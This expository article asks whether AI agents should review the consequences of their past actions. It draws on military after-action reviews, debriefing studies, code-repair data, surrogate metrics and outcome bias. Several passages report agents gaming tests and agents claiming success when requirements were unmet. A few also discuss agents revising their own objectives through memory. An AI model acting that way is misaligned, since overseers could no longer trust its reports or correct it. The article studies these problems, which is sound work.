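# Should AI agents review the consequences of their past actions?

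## What it means for an agent to review its past actions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next action, until it finishes or someone stops it. Many of its actions have effects that last after the work ends. An after-action review is a structured look back at past work, in which people compare what they intended with what happened, ask why, and decide what to keep or change. Soldiers, pilots and medical teams hold such reviews. Researchers and developers disagree about whether AI agents should too, and about what an agent should be allowed to change as a result.

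Suppose a developer at a company that sells sales-tracking software to shops asks a coding agent to change how the program stores the time of each sale, from the shop's local time to universal time. The agent reads the code, edits several files and runs the tests, which all pass, but none of them covers the month-end report. A colleague approves the change and merges it into the product. Three weeks later, a customer in Chicago runs that report and finds the totals wrong. Sales from the last evening of the month have moved into the next month, because the report still reads the stored times as local.

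The agent's trajectory is the full record of its run: the task, the agent's actions and everything the tools returned. In this case the trajectory stops at the merge and contains nothing about the customer.

### Why agents usually do not learn what their work led to

The agent's session is over by the time the customer complains. A session is one continuous stretch of work, and the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, lasts no longer than the session. The AI developer Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*.

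The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to an input, have not changed either. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual life cycle of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Model developers collect feedback and train new versions on it, but as a separate step. A model in use does not learn from its users, so if the developer asks for a similar change next month, the same model may well make the same mistake.

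That leaves agent memory, a store outside the weights that persists between sessions and that the agent can read. Often it is just a folder of text files. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes memory features as already in wide use. But a memory starts empty and holds only what a person or a program writes into it. When the Chicago customer writes to the support desk and an engineer repairs the report, the agent's memory stays the same unless the company has built a way to get information from the support desk to the agent.

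Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that language models typically aim only for outcomes within the current episode, such as answering the user's question. The coding agent's aim within its episode was a change that passed its tests and won approval, and by that measure the work succeeded.

### The Army's after-action review

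The U.S. Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s. Before that, according to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, senior leaders gave critiques as lectures. These were usually negative and came to seem counterproductive. The new method also drew on interviews that Army historians held with soldiers immediately after battle in the Second World War.

The U.S. Army's *Leader’s Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) divides the review into four parts:

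1. Participants go over the plan, including the commander's intent and the standards for the task.
2. They establish what actually happened, from as many viewpoints as possible. In a formal review the commander of the opposing force explains his side too.
3. They decide what went right and wrong, measured against the intent and the standards.
4. They work out how to do the task differently next time, and who is responsible for each change.

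A separate circular, the U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports*, frames the review as five questions, including "Why did it occur?" A review requires little equipment. In one of the guide's examples, a squad has just destroyed an enemy observation post, and the squad leader goes through the contact from start to finish, using pinecones to represent the soldiers.

The guide stresses that the review is not a critique. Participants should discuss what went wrong, not who was responsible, and if they must refer to someone, they should use the position ("the platoon leader") instead of a name. The facilitator asks open questions and does not tell soldiers what was good or bad. The rationale is that people remember more of what they discover for themselves, and that fault-finding stops them from talking candidly. Afterwards, leaders schedule retraining and revise the unit's standing procedures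 where the review exposed a problem. Current doctrine, which the U.S. Army announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), adds that units should record lessons and share them across the Army.

The same questions apply to the broken report. The agent planned to change only how the program stores times. After the change, one report put evening sales in the wrong month because the report's code assumed local time and no test checked it. Next time, the agent could search for every piece of code that reads a field before changing the field's format. Whether skipping that search was a mistake depends on what the agent could have known at the time. Calling it a mistake merely because the report broke would be outcome bias.

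### What studies of debriefing in people found

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, have measured how much such reviews help people. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 individuals and teams. On average, debriefing raised performance by *d* = 0.67 over the comparison condition. The average debrief took about 18 minutes.

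They express this as an improvement of about 25%, but their percentages match shifts in rank, not increases in output. If scores follow a normal distribution, *d* = 0.67 means that the average debriefed person or team does better than about 75% of the comparison group, while the average member of that group does better than 50%.

Three samples had extremely large effects, and some of the findings depend heavily on them:

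| Kind of debrief, in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Samples | *d*, all samples | *d*, without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Aimed at the team, scored on team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Aimed at the team, scored on individual performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In simulations | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
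| In real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Debriefs still show an overall benefit when the outliers are excluded. The advantage of matching the debrief to the level of measurement looks dramatic with the outliers included but is much smaller without them. Facilitators seem to help, but only two samples had no facilitator.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a larger effect (*d* = 0.79) than Tannenbaum and Cerasoli did. The higher figure is not evidence that reviews became more effective, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, while Keiser and Arthur counted several kinds of training result. These included attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, according to *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary by QIC-WD, a research centre on the child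 welfare workforce.

Keiser and Arthur found that reviews consistently benefited from alignment, meaning a focus on the team or the individual as appropriate, and from an objective record of the event, such as a video. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had earlier found almost no difference between debriefs with such aids (0.66) and without them (0.62), so the value of recordings is less certain than the later study alone suggests. Keiser and Arthur also found that reviews led by the participants worked best when a team reviewed its own work or when there was an objective record. According to QIC-WD, individuals who reviewed their own performance gained more when an expert led the session. A strict structure helped in the military and made little difference in healthcare.

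Many of the studies did not assign participants at random, so some of the benefit may come from differences between the groups. Most of the rigorous studies took place in training rather than ordinary work. All the participants were people, so the effect sizes do not carry over to language models.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants took an active part, the aim was improvement rather than judgement, the discussion concerned specific events, and it drew on more than one source of information. They excluded solitary reflection, such as keeping a diary. This definition matters for agents because an agent that reviews its work using only its own impressions resembles the diarist, while one that receives its trajectory together with the customer's complaint is closer to a trainee who has a video and an observer.

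### What a review is for

A review of the broken report could serve three purposes, and each makes different demands.

The most urgent task is to repair the damage. Someone has to correct the report, send out new figures and check whether other reports use the same field. Repair requires a record of what the agent changed and permission to change it again. An agent could repair all the damage without learning anything from it.

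People also need to know what happened. The colleague who approved the merge may want to look at similar changes, and the customer may have passed the wrong totals to an accountant. An accurate report is useful even when the damage cannot be repaired, as long as it reaches someone who can act on it.

A review can also change future behaviour, but only if the agent or its developers draw a lesson that applies beyond the one case. For example, if an agent breaks the month-end report by changing how a field is stored, fixing the report only repairs that case. The more general lesson is to find everything that reads a field before changing how it is stored.

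The Army's method is meant mainly to improve future performance. The evidence on debriefing also concerns improvement, since Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded performance appraisals. To explain why debriefing and appraisal mix badly among people, they cite research that raters become less accurate when administrative decisions depend on their ratings, and that people who expect punishment become defensive and share less. Evidence that debriefs improve performance therefore does not show that they produce reliable accounts for a superior, and it has no bearing on whether an agent can safely undo its own work.

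### Where a change can be stored

A review can change what an agent does next only if the change is stored somewhere. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its internal state *z*, which may include earlier conversation, memories and weights. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* stays at its starting value, so the same input always gives the same distribution of outputs for every user. In a system that learns, experience changes *z*, and they distinguish three places where this can happen.

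The nearest place a review can take effect is the current context. If the complaint had arrived while the coding agent was still at work, the developer could have pasted it into the session. The agent could then have corrected the report and taken more care with the remaining files. The correction to the code would have lasted after the session closed, but the agent would not have carried the extra care into later sessions.

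Agent memory lasts longer. The lesson about finding everything that reads a field could become a line in a file that the agent opens at the start of each task. The model's weights stay the same, and people can read, edit or delete the line. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes such a store, with a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. Several agents can share one store, so a lesson from one run may reach many others. A company can also make a shared store read-only, so that agents can consult it but not add to it.

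The third place is the weights, which developers or an automatic process change by training the model further on the run and its outcome. The agent then doesn't need to consult a file, but the training may also affect its behaviour on tasks unrelated to reports or time zones. The training is also hard to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that people can delete a harmful document from a store but have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

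An agent's weights can change without the agent learning by itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "continual learning" only for systems that adapt automatically as they gain experience, not for new versions that a developer releases. An automatic update can add a lesson to the weights overnight without anyone seeing it, while a developer's release can add the same lesson months later, after testing.

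### Three answers

Silver and Sutton hold that agents should learn from their own experience. They argue that models that imitate people are running out of useful human data and cannot go far beyond what people already know. They want agents to have long "streams" of experience and to learn from grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment after the agent has acted. They contrast these with "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. In those terms, the colleague who approved the merge was prejudging it, and the customer's complaint was a grounded signal. Users' feedback would still adjust which signals the agent pursues.

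They accept that this raises some risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits. A learning agent could notice that its behaviour is causing distress and adjust, and people could correct a badly chosen reward step by step, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

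The opposite answer is that deployed agents should stay fixed while people turn lessons into tested releases. Developers would add the broken report to their collected feedback, train a new version, and release it only after evaluating it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that under this arrangement, users get the same model that evaluators tested. If the weights change with every interaction, the evaluators' findings apply to a system that no longer exists. The Initiative does not demand that agents stay fixed, however. It acknowledges that a frozen coding assistant repeats a mistake even after a user has corrected it a hundred times, and it expects strong commercial pressure towards models that adapt. It suggests, among other things, limiting how far a model may drift before someone has to evaluate it again.

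A middle view is that agents should check, report and repair, but not rewrite their own rules. The coding agent would go back to its merged change after a few weeks, look through error logs and support tickets, tell the developer about the report and help to fix it. A person would have to approve any new rule for its future work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses the worry behind this restriction, which is that agents could reason about their own objectives and revise them, and that goals could spread from one copy of a model to another through shared memory. A note about checking which reports use a field is very different from a revised objective, but both could enter the same memory file, so people would have to decide which kinds of entry an agent may make alone.

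## What an agent can find out about the effects of its actions

The customer's complaint about the broken sales report was a feedback signal, which is any observation that gives the agent or its developer information about an outcome. The earlier signals, from the tests and the colleague who approved the change, had all been positive.

Signals about a coding agent's work arrive over anything from seconds to months, and different people hold the records:

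| Signal | Usual delay | Who holds the record | Does it reach the agent? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results and tests | Seconds to minutes | The agent's own trajectory | Yes, during the run | Anything that no test covers |
| The user's reply or correction | Minutes to hours | The conversation log | Yes, if the session is still open | Faults the user has not noticed |
| Code review | Hours to days | The code-hosting site | If someone restarts the agent with the comments | Faults that appear only in use |
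| Reverts, later fixes and complaints | Days to weeks | The code-hosting site and the support desk | Rarely | Quiet repairs, and customers who don't complain |
| Incidents and business results | Weeks to months | Operations, finance and other departments | Rarely | Which of many changes was responsible |
| Effects on third parties | Unknown | Often nobody | Almost never | Harm that nobody connects with the agent |

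### Tool results and tests

A patch can pass the test an agent chose and still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which a coding agent, using the model Qwen3.6-27B, wrote a patch and passed a test of its own choosing. Hidden tests then determined whether the patch was correct. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, presumably in an older version, and 28% of those patches failed the hidden tests. When the agent ran other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 40% failed.

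Even so, an agent can find out the effects of its actions more easily in software than in some other fields. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that errors in software surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to check it, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with.

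Both kinds of feedback can occur within a single task. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in Odoo, a system that companies use to manage orders, stock and invoices. A malformed request immediately produced an error message, but a poor business decision usually didn't. In one scenario, the instructions allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name instead of checking the address, and the code ran without errors. Agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had met the requirements. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but Odoo still wouldn't warn them about the ones they made.

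### The user's reply

A user can tell the agent about problems that tests miss, but only after noticing them. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of help a user might give after the agent's work fails. The user can explain how to fix it, point out the faulty behaviour, say only that it failed, or say nothing and move on to the next request.

In one study, ten coding agents each built 73 software features in stages without feedback from the user, extending their own earlier code each time. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error.

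Those errors also damaged later work. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Hard features may explain some of this difference, since they are hard at every stage. But Wang and colleagues found inherited defects in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. They did not measure how much a user's reply would have helped.

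### Review, reverts and later fixes

Code reviewers catch some of what tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They would have turned down about half of the changes that had passed an automated grader. Reviewers are also inconsistent, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR, which evaluates AI models and ran the study, adjusted its estimate for this. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

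A review before the merge is still what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, and many changes do not get even that. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) have no recorded human review. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and found that a merge did not reliably indicate good code.

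Three studies have used public repositories to follow agents' code changes after they were merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later changes that repaired the original ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, in which someone undoes a change. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects.

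| Study | What it counted | Follow-up | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Changes with a verified later fix | 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | Changes followed by a revert | 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug fix later altered | 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

The choice of signal affects which agent looks better. In one study, OpenAI's Codex had far fewer reverts than Cognition's Devin, but in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 5.5% of Codex's changes needed a verified fix, against 3.7% of Devin's. Both studies drew on the same collection of pull requests, though they selected projects differently. Neither assigned tasks at random, so the figures also reflect what people asked each agent to do.

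All three methods could miss the broken sales report, because the engineer would probably fix it in the report's own code and might not touch the agent's files. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a fix only if it touched a file that the original change had touched. Kraishan tracked the file that each pull request had changed most, and Xia and Miller tracked the lines that the agent had written.

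### Incidents, business results and third parties

Later signals are closer to what the company cares about but harder to connect with a particular action. *Eluna* (2026) describes an agent that monitors robotic conveyors in a warehouse and follows written procedures when a measurement crosses a threshold. The agent had processed about 8,000 triggers and produced 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. Experts who read its trajectories judged that it had carried out the procedures correctly. The remaining errors came from gaps in the procedures and from poor input data.

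That is good evidence that the agent did as instructed. Someone would have to check the repair record to find out whether a ticket led a mechanic to a real fault. Early feedback also indicated that staff resolved problems much faster than before. This is a business result, but it covers the whole deployment, so the agent can't learn from it which of its tickets were useful.

People outside the company are the hardest to hear from. If the Chicago customer's accountant used the wrong totals in a tax return, the accountant might correct the return without ever learning that an agent had changed the software, and the developer would have no record of the extra work. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, in which failures can arise between agents from different organisations that no single organisation's controls can reach.

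### Delay, and whether an action can be undone

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes they observed within 30 days came in the first week. A review at the end of that week would miss about half of them, as well as anything that surfaced after the 30 days. Meanwhile, the agent may have repeated the mistake elsewhere.

How much a delay costs depends on what the agent did. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that determine how closely someone should monitor an agent while it works:

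- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. They are high when an agent can see sensitive financial data or alter critical code, and low when it schedules meetings or summarises text.
- Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure afterwards. Payments, deleted data and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment is reversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. Choosing its own tools and keeping a memory across sessions both increase the need for monitoring.

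Reviewing an action afterward is most useful when the action is reversible, because a problem discovered late can still be fixed. Reviewing a mistaken payment may help prevent the next one, but only a check before or during the payment can stop the first. Many actions are only partly reversible. The company can reverse the coding agent's change in minutes, but it cannot recall the wrong totals once the customer has sent them to someone else.

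Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and can overwhelm people with alerts. It also counts memory, such as a store of lessons, among the features that call for closer monitoring, which complicates the case for reviews.

### Selective reporting

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes and 50 of them cause a defect. Customers report some of the defects, engineers repair others without reporting them, and nobody notices the rest. The company traces 20 defects to the changes that caused them. A review that counts only those 20 gives a failure rate of 2%, when the true rate is 5%.

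The 980 changes with no known defects look like successes, but 30 of them, about 3%, are defective. If the agent draws lessons from its "successful" changes, some of those lessons will come from failures. The 20 known defects are also unlikely to be typical, because a crash gets reported sooner than a slightly wrong total. The agent could become very good at avoiding crashes and keep producing wrong totals.

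The measured failure rate also changes when reporting changes. If the company improves its complaint form and traces 40 of the 50 defects, the measured rate doubles to 4%, although the agent works as before. A second agent with 40 defects, 30 of them traced, would look worse than the first agent did at 2%, even though it caused fewer defects.

Looser tracing creates the opposite error by counting unrelated fixes. For each merged change, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first collected every fix that touched one of the same files within the next 30 days. They found a possible fix for 22.9% of agents' merged changes. After people and a language model checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change, the figure fell to 4.5%. Counting every possible fix as a failure would therefore overstate the agents' failure rate about fivefold.

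### Shared causes

Even a complete list of later problems would not show which actions caused them. Changes, fixes and complaints may all increase together in a busy month. An agent may also fail more often because it gets the hardest tasks, and some failures are partly bad luck, which the next section covers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that within seven days of a pull request labelled as AI-written, the same developer opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But these developers also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often, which defects should not cause. A direct estimate of the excess of fixes over features was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. The developers seem simply to have been busier, so the extra bug fixes alone do not show that AI-written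 code needs more repair. The study had no data on which files each change touched, so it could not rule out a real effect on particular changes.

Xia and Miller's comparison accounts for differences between projects and between file types, and it still shows more bug fixes to agents' code. People made over half of those fixes. Agents' code therefore probably did need more correction in the projects Xia and Miller studied, but an agent cannot tell from this whether a particular complaint was its fault. To find out, someone has to compare the complaint with the change itself, as the engineer did with the sales report.

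### Using an early signal in place of a late outcome

If the outcome that matters takes months to arrive, a company can try to predict it from something it can measure now, which economists and medical researchers call a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this works.

Call the action *A*, the early signal *S* and the late outcome *Y*. The following always holds:

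E[*Y* | *A*] = E[ E[*Y* | *S*, *A*] | *A* ]

In words, the average outcome of an action is the average outcome at each value of the early signal, weighted by how often the action produces that value. The inner term requires late outcomes for the new action, which nobody has yet. The surrogate index replaces it with a prediction from past records:

E[*Y* | *A*] = E[ E[*Y* | *S*] | *A* ]

An agent can safely use the early signal *S* in place of the outcome *Y* under two conditions. The first is surrogacy, which means that *S* carries the whole effect of the action *A* on *Y*, so once *S* is known, *A* gives no further information about *Y*. The second is comparability, which means that the link between *S* and *Y* is the same for the new action as in the old records. To attribute a difference between two actions' results to the actions themselves, the agent must also assume that nothing else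 explains it. Assigning the actions at random justifies this assumption.

Suppose past records show that 3% of changes that passed their tests caused a defect, compared with 20% of changes that failed them and were accepted anyway. The company's current agent passes the tests 80% of the time, so its predicted defect rate is 0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 20% = 6.4%. A new agent that passes 95% of the time looks much safer, with a predicted rate of 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.9%.

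But this agent may pass more often because it writes code that satisfies the tests and neglects everything else. If 8% of its passing changes cause a defect, its true defect rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 8.6%, and the predicted ranking of the two agents is wrong.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library, a package of code that other programs can reuse. They checked the library's behaviour through a small demonstration program, using 222 hidden tests. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that scored between 148 and 189.

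In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but they could not see the test code. One agent ignored the tests, built a real library and scored 161. The other eleven runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent had put some of the working code directly into the demonstration program, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. One run that scored 221 had produced a single 1,758-line file and no library.

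Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing parts of the libraries with code that did nothing. In one of the affected runs, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, but the same replacement made 12 of them fail in a run with a real library. The instructions had specified a reusable library, and in six of the twelve runs they also described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

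When the agents had no access to the tests, a passing test was evidence that the library worked. Once they had access and could work towards the score, a passing test no longer guaranteed this, so comparability failed. Surrogacy also failed, because access to the tests affected the library in a way that the score did not measure. This was one task with two agents, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is.

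The signal can also diverge from the outcome even when no test in the agent's loop is faulty. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) compared ways of having agents build a system that turns questions into database queries. When the model GLM worked more autonomously, its score on a public benchmark rose by 11 points, but the number of its queries that failed to compile in production also rose, from 11 to 23.

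Early signals can still be useful. Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California, and employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate its effect over nine years. But early employment closely resembles later employment, and the trainees had no reason to make only the first six quarters look good. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) examines another difficulty, that something unmeasured may influence both the early signal and the outcome. For instance, careful teams may write better tests and also cause fewer defects, in which case getting a careless agent to pass more tests would not necessarily reduce the defects it causes.

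Online platforms have long experience of judging long-term effects from early results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from such companies, who agreed that an early effect is rarely in the opposite direction to the long-term effect. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

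In some cases, though, early results don't predict later ones. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. One participant gave the example of a company that notices that engagement at seven days predicts engagement at 60 days, and so might send everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement would rise, but it would no longer predict engagement at 60 days.

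Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company has to run at least some long experiments to know whether its early signals predict late outcomes. This is because, as Athey and colleagues explain, testing surrogacy (the assumption that an action affects the late outcome only through the early signals) requires data that record the action and the late outcome together. A coding agent could do the equivalent by following a random sample of merged changes for several months and inspecting them even when nobody has complained.

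### Asking for ratings after the consequences

Users' ratings are another early signal, and developers train models on them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, so the model can raise it by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing people the consequences of a model's advice before they rate it. A second model simulates these consequences, because waiting for real ones is slow and sometimes harmful. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper decides whether to buy, learns from the simulation whether the product meets the requirement, and then rates the advice. The simulation does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so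 the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

The researchers trained small Llama models on ratings from a larger model that played the shopper. When the larger model gave its ratings immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with either an RLHF chatbot or one trained with hindsight. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product. "True utility" was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

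| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated a chatbot that helped users almost the same as one that left users worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

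In the experiment, the researchers had a complete table of every product's features, which a real deployment lacks. A simulation of the change to the sales software would have revealed the fault only if it had included the month-end report, which neither the agent nor the reviewer had thought of. Selective reporting also remains a problem, because participants who bought nothing received no further information and would never find out if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

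### What developers record today

Companies already log much of what happens during an agent's run. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists prompts, tool arguments, edited files, test results, human interventions, costs and the task's final outcome among the things detailed logging can capture. A reviewer can tell from such a log alone when an agent keeps editing irrelevant files or repeating a failed strategy.

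It is harder for an agent to find out whether it did a task correctly. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), which draws on IBM's experience with agents that write lessons from records of their own runs, notes that production logs rarely contain an authoritative pass or fail for each task. Benchmarks do, so a method that works well on a benchmark may have much less feedback to learn from in a company.

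Systems that tell an agent the outcome of its actions weeks later are still hard to find. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its model on signals from users. In most published work on slower outcomes, researchers reconstruct what happened from public records, long after the agent has finished.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a language model to link fixes to earlier changes, using only titles, descriptions, commit messages and edits to shared files. When the model identified a direct fix, people agreed 90% of the time. A company could run a similar check every night and write the results to the agent's memory. These results might often describe the agent's own repairs, since 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent product, possibly in a session with no record of the original work. To catch a fault like the one in the sales report, the company would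 also have to connect support desk complaints with the code's history, and keep both long enough to compare them.

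## Telling a bad decision from bad luck

If the company does pass the Chicago customer's complaint to the agent, the agent learns that its change broke a report, but it can't tell from the complaint alone whether the change was a bad decision. Good decisions sometimes turn out badly and careless ones often turn out well, so an agent that judges its decisions only by their results will sometimes learn the wrong lesson. People readily make this mistake, and so do some language models.

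### How outcomes distort people's judgement

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students showed outcome bias, rating the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions.

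Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings after successes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed the bias in their ratings.

A reader might suspect that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

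Later studies found the same bias in much larger groups. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave each of 692 people one version of the bypass case. The difference in ratings between success and failure was large (*d* = 0.77 to 1.1), and it persisted among people who said that outcomes should not count (*d* = 0.64). In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death.

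Hindsight bias is a different error, which makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which people read about an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were told beforehand that one of the four had happened. People who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while people who were told that the British won gave it 57%. Across 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome always raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average, even when the report was false.

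Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. People who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution than did people who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 people (*d* = 0.60), and two failed ones.

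Both errors could affect a review of the broken sales report. A reviewer with hindsight bias would think it had been obvious that the month-end report assumed local time. A reviewer with outcome bias could estimate the risk correctly and still condemn the decision because it went wrong this time.

### Outcome and hindsight bias in language models

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models tended to exaggerate the effects that people show. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the models' effects were much larger than people's in an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility. Those models are now about three years old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

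Models that grade other models' work can have a similar weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and checks only whether the final result is correct. A reviewer with this weakness would recommend a careless run as an example to follow if it ended well.

Telling a model to disregard later events may not be enough. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reason as of a given date, and found that later events the models had learned about in training often influenced their answers, even when the prompt set an explicit cutoff. But the outcome of an agent's own run is usually not in the reviewing model's training data, so a company can withhold it until the model has judged the decision from the trajectory up to that point.

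### How much one outcome should count

Outcomes are still evidence, and Baron and Hershey give two reasons to take them into account. First, if a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was careless. This reason is weaker for an agent with a complete trajectory, which records most of what the agent had seen. Second, outcomes reveal how likely a result is next time. For example, someone drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck learns how many of them are red, but would learn nothing if they already knew the deck was ordinary and put each card back.

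Suppose a tool has succeeded in 180 of 200 runs. If every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the estimated reliability after *s* successes in *n* runs is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This gives 181/202, or about 0.896. After one more failure it is 181/203, or about 0.892, still far above a rival tool with a reliability of 0.60. The same failure matters more when the record is short:

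| Record so far | Estimated reliability | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|
| 180 successes in 200 runs | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| 18 successes in 20 runs | 0.864 | 0.826 |
| 2 successes in 2 runs | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| No runs | 0.500 | 0.333 |

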